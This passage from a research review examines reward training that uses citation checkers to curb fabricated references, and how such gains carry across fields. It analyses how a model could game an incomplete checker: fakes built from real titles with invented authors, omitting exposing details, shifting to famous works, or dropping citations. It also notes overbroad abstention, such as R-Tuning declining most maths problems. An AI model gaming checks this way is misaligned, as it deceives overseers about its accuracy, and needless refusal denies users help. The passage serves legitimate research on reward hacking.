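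Naboulsi alone labeled the hand-checked citations, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The figure of 12 out of 20 is also rough, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 78%.

### How coverage changes the reward

Neither Goyal nor Ovcharov calculates how coverage affects training, but it can be calculated from Goyal's reward. Apart from the small deduction for uncited sentences, a reference scores +1 if the checker verifies it and −2 if not. In a field where the index has coverage *q*, a model that cites only real works, and cites them correctly, therefore scores an average of 3*q* − 2 per reference, which is negative when coverage is below two thirds.

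Some literatures are far below that. *Beyond openness* (2025) compared OpenAlex, one of the two indexes Goyal used, with the Chinese database Wanfang Data. Of 6.45 million articles in 734 Chinese journals, OpenAlex contained 1.55 million. Real references can also fail for reasons other than coverage. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested CheckIfExist, the tool that Goyal adapted, on 71 real references from three documents, and it wrongly flagged 34. The table treats the share of real references that pass as *q*:

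| Real references | Share that pass | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal's own test set | 92% | +0.77 |
| The three documents | 52% | −0.44 |
| Articles in the Chinese journals | 24% | −1.28 |
| Chinese articles on politics and law | 19% | −1.42 |

The last three rows probably understate how well Goyal's checker would work. Some of the errors in the three documents came from extracting references from PDFs, and a model that writes plain text doesn't need that step. Goyal's checker also searches Crossref, which may contain some of the Chinese articles that OpenAlex lacks.

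A negative average score does harm only when the model has a higher-scoring alternative, because GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question. A fake reference that always fails scores −2, so a real one still scores higher on average wherever the index has any coverage. If citing nothing scored 0, though, a perfectly accurate model would do best to stop citing in any field with coverage below two thirds. Goyal's penalty of −1 for an answer without references lowers that threshold to one third, but coverage of the Chinese journals is below even that.

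The other option is to cite famous work. Suppose a model cites a narrow field without error, but the index covers only 60% of that field. The index contains every famous paper in the wider discipline, but the model invents one in four of its references to that literature. A specialist reference then earns −0.20 on average and a famous one earns +0.25, so training would push the model toward the famous literature. Its true fabrication rate would rise from zero to 25%, even though the rate measured by the checker would fall from 40% to 25%.

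Goyal's trained model shifted toward citing famous journals, but this doesn't prove that the checker's coverage caused the shift, because models also memorize famous papers best. Goyal reports that the checker tended to reject real references to conference proceedings, preprints available only on arXiv, and works with short titles. A reward based on this checker would therefore discourage a model from citing much of the computer science literature.

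### Random errors and blind spots

Experiments suggest that a model can still learn when some of its rewards are randomly wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct results, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. The model still learned because correct results outnumbered reversed ones.

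Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a general condition. In their mathematical model of GRPO, training improves a model as long as

$$J = \text{share of good answers accepted} - \text{share of bad answers accepted} > 0$$

A checker's errors slow learning but don't change its end result as long as *J*, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, stays above zero. In programming experiments with a small Qwen model, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. By this standard, an index that covers 24% of real references would be good enough if the checker accepted fewer than 24% of fakes.

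The condition doesn't apply to index gaps, because it assumes that every good answer has the same chance of acceptance. The checker always rejects a real paper that is missing from the index, so that paper's chance of acceptance is no higher than a fake's, and more training can't correct the mistake. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random errors "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

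They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass, and these judges' mistakes are less random. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% for real tests. They did only one training run with each judge, and the smaller one may simply have made more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blind spots. Training copies of one citing model against indexes with different coverage would test this effect directly, but nobody appears to have done it.

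### False alarms and misses

If the checker rejects a real reference, the model can only learn to avoid that work, which distorts what it cites. The model can exploit a checker that accepts fakes, because each accepted fake receives the full reward, which makes similar fakes more likely.

The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in training. Suppose a checker accepts 2% of a model's fakes, and all of them combine a real title with invented authors. An editor could reasonably ignore that rate, but a model that learned to write only that kind of fake would pass every time. Goyal's test found zero misses, but it used at most 12 fakes, and the trained model wrote none of them, so the result is weak evidence about the fakes that model might learn to produce.

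Published papers already contain fabricated references that could pass a lookup. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* classed 13 references in 50 survey papers as fabricated, and two of these carry the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper. One has the identifier of *Self-Refine*, but its title adds "with GPT-4" and its list of authors is invented. A lookup that tested only the identifier would accept it. The audit's first automated pass classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Nine of the 13 recombined details of real publications, and comparing authors exposed only two of those nine.

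With a stricter matching rule, a reference checker accepts fewer fabricated references but usually rejects more real ones. In training, accepting fabricated references is the more urgent problem because the model can learn to produce more of the kind that pass. Rejecting real references is harder to notice, since the measured fabrication rate can fall while the model cites a narrower range of works.

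### Leaving some references undecided

A reference missing from an index isn't necessarily fabricated, so one remedy is for the checker to give −2 only when it finds a contradiction, such as an article number beyond the end of a legal code or a DOI that leads to a different work. A reference that it couldn't find would score 0. A real reference would then earn *q* on average, which is never negative.

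There is good evidence that how a checker treats failed lookups matters for measurement. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* counted a failed lookup against the reference, which is why its PDF errors did so much harm. It classed 939 citations as untraceable, and none turned out to be fabricated. The corrected audit separates "not found" from "not checked".

The idea is untested as a training method and has an obvious weakness. A fake that the checker can't contradict also scores 0, which is much better than −2. The model could learn to leave out the details that would expose a fake, or to invent old books with no identifier. It would also still score higher by citing famous works, because they are nearly always in the index.

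### Adding more indexes

*CiteAudit* blames some false alarms on checkers that rely on too few databases, or on databases that are too similar. The obvious solution is to search more of them, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* compared five checkers on the same 71 real references and 33 faulty ones:

| Checker | Databases | Real references wrongly flagged | Faulty references missed |
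|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Hallucinator | More than 8 | 28 | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | 3 | 34 | 2 |
| RefChecker | 5, plus web search | 36 | 1 |
| HalRef | 4 | 53 | 9 |

The checker with the most databases didn't have the fewest false alarms. The checkers also differ in how they read PDFs and match titles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of databases. In a more direct test, Goyal removed Semantic Scholar from the checker, and none of the verdicts on 47 references changed.

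An additional index helps only if it contains records the others lack. Naboulsi needed CourtListener, a database of US court decisions, because academic indexes don't contain case law. Ovcharov settled most of the disputed citations with a registry of statutes, which lists them whether or not a court has cited them. For Chinese articles, adding Wanfang Data would probably help more than adding another international index.

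Another option is to check references against the model's own search results, as Shao and colleagues did when training DR Tulu. The checker then has a complete list of what the model retrieved, so it can't reject a retrieved source for being missing from an index. But coverage then depends on the search engine, because the model can't retrieve a work that the engine lacks.

### Checking the checker by hand

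Human audits have the best support of the three remedies. A sample of just 20 accepted citations exposed the fault in Naboulsi's lookup, and the registered plan required Naboulsi to record an amendment if more than 8% of such citations were wrong. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a review of 326 doubtful references identified the 13 fabrications and 19 real works that the indexes lacked.

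An audit can still mislead if it covers only the references that the checker rejected. In the first version of the paper, Ovcharov had already reported that all 54 flagged citations were real, but took this as a sign that the method was cautious and never missed a fake, although nobody had looked for fakes among the citations it accepted.

During training, a developer would need to regularly audit both accepted and rejected references, preferably with two people labeling them independently. If 5% of accepted references are fake, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. The developer should also keep a copy of the index. A routine update overwrote Ovcharov's sparse graph, so nobody can rerun the original evaluation.

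## Do the gains carry over to other fields?

Most training experiments on citations stay within one field. Goyal, for example, trained models on questions about the pandemic and tested them on other medical questions. Developers can't train a model separately for every discipline and legal system, so a remedy is far more useful if it also works outside the field used in training.

### What could transfer

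Memory of particular works carries over least to other fields, because practice at recalling cancer trials can't teach a model the names of court cases. Practice might still improve recall in general, as it did in *Beyond Reasoning*, but that experiment covered only short factual questions.

The habit of abstaining or leaving out risky details has a better chance of carrying over, because it requires only a rough estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong. It can also carry over too broadly. R-Tuning, for example, led a model to decline most mathematics problems. Some habits are useless in other fields, such as the one Goyal's model learned of leaving out DOIs, which court decisions don't normally have.

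Skill at searching should carry over to other fields if the search engine stays the same, because picking out the distinctive words in a passage helps in any field. The cues a detector uses depend more on each field's conventions. Naser's classifier already did much worse on some unseen models than on others, and it relied partly on author lists, which citations to court cases don't have.

Some evidence suggests that the habit of inventing references isn't specific to one field. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate (the share of answers with a fabricated citation) more in post-trained models than in base models. The gap was 48.5 percentage points for academic papers, 48.9 for medicine and 42.5 for US case law. If a single habit causes all three increases, training against it in one field could help in the others. But post-training data probably covers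 many fields, so the models could also have learned the habit separately in each.

### Searching biomedical papers after training on computer science

Choi and colleagues trained AttriCite only on computer science papers, then tested it on 143 passages from biomedical articles published in 2025. The passages came from articles on medical imaging and cancer genomics. These are the shares of passages for which each system found the cited paper, with 95% intervals:

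| System | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed query, top result | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 49.4% (45.6–53.2) | 42.9% (40.2–45.5) |
| AttriCite | 59.8% (59.3–60.2) | 54.1% (46.3–61.9) |
| Gain from training | 10.4 points | 11.2 points |

The whole gain carried over. In both fields, training eliminated about a fifth of the failures, and biomedicine remained about six points harder.

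The size of the biomedical gain is uncertain. The intervals in the table account only for variation among three runs, not for which passages happened to be in the test. The wider interval for the computer science gain, 6.4 to 14.5 points, accounts for the choice of passages. If biomedical passages vary as much, the interval for a test with 143 of them would be about 5 to 17 points.

The biomedical searches used Semantic Scholar's Medicine filter, which returns only papers the index assigns to that field. Both models had the filter, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But someone had to choose it, and a writing assistant that moved between fields would need to choose the right one itself.

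This is also a fairly small change of field. About a third of the passages concern medical imaging, which borrows many methods from computer science, and there are no separate results for the two subjects. The search engine and its commands also stayed the same. Testing on a legal database would show whether the model had learned to search in general or only to search Semantic Scholar. Like the computer science result, this one concerns finding sources, not fabrication.

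### Training for factuality in one field and testing in another

Experiments on factual writing separate the fields more fully, although they count false claims rather than fabricated references. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained models on biographies, plots of books and films, or explanations of medical terms, then tested each model in all three fields. The models wrote their own training texts. Software split each text into single claims, removed those that looked false and merged the rest. If no claims remained, a refusal replaced the text.

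In the version below, a classifier decided which claims looked false from the model's internal states. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported in answers from Mistral-7B:

| Test field | Untrained | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| Plots | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
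| Medical terms | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 |

A simple way to measure transfer is to divide the gain from training in another field by the gain from training in the test field itself:

$$\text{carry-over}_{i\to j}=\frac{G_{ij}}{G_{jj}}$$

Here *G*<sub>ij</sub> is the improvement over the untrained model after training in field *i* and testing in field *j*. When tested on biographies, the model gained 39.0 points from training on plots and 47.0 from training on biographies, so the carry-over is 83%. For the other pairs it ranges from 51% to 80%.

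Much of this improvement came from writing less. The untrained model made about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were correct. After training on plots, it made about 14, of which roughly 9 were correct, and it refused 44.5% of the requests. In a control within the biography field, training on claims chosen at random, true or false, raised the score from 29.6% to 53.4%. This is about half of the full gain and suggests how much brevity can contribute. There was no such control for transfer between fields.

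Plots are an exception, because brevity can't explain the gain there. The untrained model and the one trained on biographies both made about ten claims per plot, but the number of correct claims rose from about one to six.

Abstention transferred much less consistently. The model trained on biographies refused 29.3% of requests for biographies, but only 2.5% of requests for plots and none for medical terms. Training on plots, however, produced more refusals on biographies than on plots. Developers can't assume that a model that has learned to abstain in one field will also abstain in another.

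Llama-2-7B showed a similar overall pattern, except that training on medical terms lowered its score on plots. The score fell from 47.4% to 46.4% when the software filtered the training claims using the model's internal states, and to 38.2% when it filtered them against Wikipedia.

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller transfer with a version of DPO that ignores false sentences in preferred answers and true sentences in rejected ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions about many topics and tested it on 183 requests for biographies. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The same change in a bibliography would remove about half of the fake references and about a quarter of the real ones.

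Gu and colleagues also found that adding new topics to the training set helped more than adding questions about topics already in it, and that topics close to those in the test helped most. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) likewise found that training had less effect on less similar questions. It compared models fine-tuned on familiar facts with models fine-tuned on unfamiliar ones. The difference in accuracy persisted on questions similar to the training data but nearly vanished on MMLU, a broad exam whose questions were much less similar.

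Training in one field may even do harm in another. Chen and colleagues measured existing reasoning models, whose developers had used reinforcement learning mainly for mathematics and programming. On average, 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1 were true, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) had the same two models pick the correct one of two answers, and R1 was right 51.8% of the time and V3 70.6%. Chen and colleagues' main result, from rewarding a model for true claims, doesn't test transfer because they used general questions for both training and testing.

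These comparisons are between finished models, which differ in more than the subject of their training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), however, found that models generally hallucinate less when they go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It found more hallucination when developers used only reinforcement learning or only fine-tuning on another model's answers. The order and type of training may therefore matter as much as the field.

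### Signals inside the model

Another possibility is to detect fabrication from a model's internal states, which might show a pattern common to every field. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. Naboulsi built probes for the final release of Tülu 3 8B. Each probe used the numbers from one layer, averaged over all the words in a statement or citation.

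One probe learned from 4,026 general statements, half of them true and half false. Another learned from citations that the model had written, and its test used citations from different questions. The scores are AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of Naser's classifier, on which 0.5 is chance:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| General statements | Other general statements | 0.947 |
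| General statements | Citations | 0.434 |
| Citations | Citations from new questions | 0.886 |

The score of 0.434 is no better than chance, and it doesn't mean that the signal was reversed. When Naboulsi shuffled the training labels 20 times, the probes scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on citations. The choice of layer doesn't explain the low score, because the best of the 33 layers reached only 0.528.

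The probe's score of 0.886 shows that the model's internal states contain information that separates real citations from fabricated ones, but not that the model knows a citation is fake or uses this information when it writes. Naboulsi ruled out one simple explanation, that the probe detects hard questions. A similar probe, trained to predict how readily the base model cites anything in response to a question, scored only 0.522 at detecting fabrications.

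The probe could still be relying on the citation's field. Naboulsi's judge classified 57.5% of the legal citations it reviewed as real, compared with 33.7% of academic and 27.2% of medical ones, so a probe that only recognized legal citations would beat chance. Naboulsi kept the training and test questions separate but mixed the three fields, so the 0.886 is not evidence of transfer between them. Training the probe on two fields and testing it on the third would be an easy way to check for transfer.

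The general probe's failure is equally limited evidence. It shows that what this probe learned about false statements doesn't carry over to citations, but the model could still have a general signal of its own errors. The probe may have failed because a bibliographic reference differs in form from a sentence about science.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer between fields. They trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small models and tested each classifier on six kinds of question, including law, finance and school science. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. The tasks also differed between fields, from identifying a court's holding to judging the sentiment of financial news, so they may explain some of the drop. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found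 that probes for truthfulness mostly fail on new tasks. *ICR Probe* (2025) found a smaller average drop of 8.6% between datasets, though different datasets can cover the same field.

Even a signal that transfers to another field needs a new threshold. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Detectors with thresholds set on the scientific answers had an F1 score of about 0.06 on the commonsense ones. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would score 0.05 on the commonsense questions and 0.96 on the scientific ones, so the scores mostly reflect how common hallucinations are.

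A detector that compares a claim with a supplied source may carry over to other fields better, because it doesn't depend on having learned the field's literature. For instance, training the self-play detector on HotpotQA improved its results on the varied sources in LLM-AggreFact.

### How law, medicine and computer science differ

Fields differ in what identifies a work and in what can go wrong when a program looks it up:

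| | Law | Medicine | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual identifier | Volume and page of a law report, or article of a code | DOI or PubMed number | DOI or arXiv number |
| Where to check it | Court and statute databases | PubMed and general indexes | arXiv and general indexes |
| Typical obstacle | Unpublished decisions, missing records | Paywalls and blocked pages | Several versions of one paper |
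| Why dates matter | Repeal and amendment | Retraction | Preprints and sequels |

The same mistake can also matter more in one field than in another. If a medical reference has the wrong page number, readers can still find the article by its title. But many court cases have similar names, so a wrong volume or page can leave readers unable to tell which case the writer meant. A model that learned from medical papers to treat page numbers as minor details would give them too little weight in legal citations.

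These differences affect measurement too. Naboulsi's judge could search the web but not CourtListener, and it reached a verdict on 48.5% of legal citations after a single lookup, compared with 31.8% of academic and 23.1% of medical ones. It classified 90% of those legal citations as real. Naboulsi suspects that it often confirmed the name of a case without checking the volume and page, which would hide fabrications. In medicine, the judge more often failed to open pages. When it reviewed citations that the lookup had accepted, it left 3.6% of the medical ones undecided, against 2.1% of the academic ones, and more than a quarter of those medical verdicts mentioned blocked access. A model could therefore seem to fabricate less in law only because the judge checks legal citations less thoroughly.

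Dates matter most in law. A repealed article of a code may be the wrong authority for a current dispute even if the citation was correct ten years ago. A retracted paper, by contrast, still exists, and an old computer science paper remains a valid source for what it reported. Rewarding a model for citing papers that exist in medicine or computer science therefore gives it no practice at checking whether a law is still in force. A checker for legal questions would need the date of the events as well as the citation.

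### A three-by-three experiment

For the most convincing test, a researcher would train a copy of the same model in each of the three fields, with the same reward, number of questions and amount of training, then test every copy in all three. A fourth copy could be trained on an equal mixture of the fields, to test whether variety helps as much as Gu and colleagues' results suggest. Each version would need several runs.

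Naboulsi's 900 questions, split equally among law, medicine and academic papers, would be a good starting point for the test. The academic questions range from psychology to materials science, so the researcher would have to replace many of them with computer science questions. The set is also public, so newer models may have seen it in training.

Each field would need its own checker, and researchers would have to measure that checker's coverage. Otherwise, a poor legal index could make successful transfer look like failure. People who know the field should also check a sample by hand. Naboulsi warns that a reviewer who can't tell whether a citation to a US law report leads to a real case would add errors.

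The experiment should report four results for each combination of training and test field:

- **Fabrication:** the share of references that identify no existing work, with metadata errors counted separately.
- **Relevance:** the share of real references that help answer the question, and in law, the share still in force on the relevant date.
- **Abstention:** the share of answers without references, reported separately for each type of question.
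- **Number of references:** the average number of real and fabricated references per answer.

A fabrication rate alone could be misleading. Suppose a model gives ten references before training, five of them real, and four afterwards, three of them real. Its fabrication rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the reader has lost two real sources. The combination of results would help to identify what had transferred:

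| Change in a field absent from training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer fabricated references, as many or more real ones | Better recall, or better judgment of which references to trust |
| Fewer of both, with more abstention on every type of question | General caution |
| More abstention, but only on unanswerable questions | A better sense of when no source exists |
| Fewer fabricated references, but less relevant real ones | A shift to famous works |
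| No change | Learning specific to the training field |

If two models each fabricate in about half of their answers, 300 test questions per field would give a margin of error of about eight points for the difference between them. Comparing the models question by question would narrow it somewhat. If training lowers the fabrication rate by 30 points in its own field and half of that gain carries over, the 15-point drop in another field would be detectable. If training lowers the rate by only ten points, the corresponding five-point drop would be too small to detect. Goyal's existence reward lowered the share of failed references by only four to nine points, so a test of that method would need either many more questions or a stronger effect in the original field.
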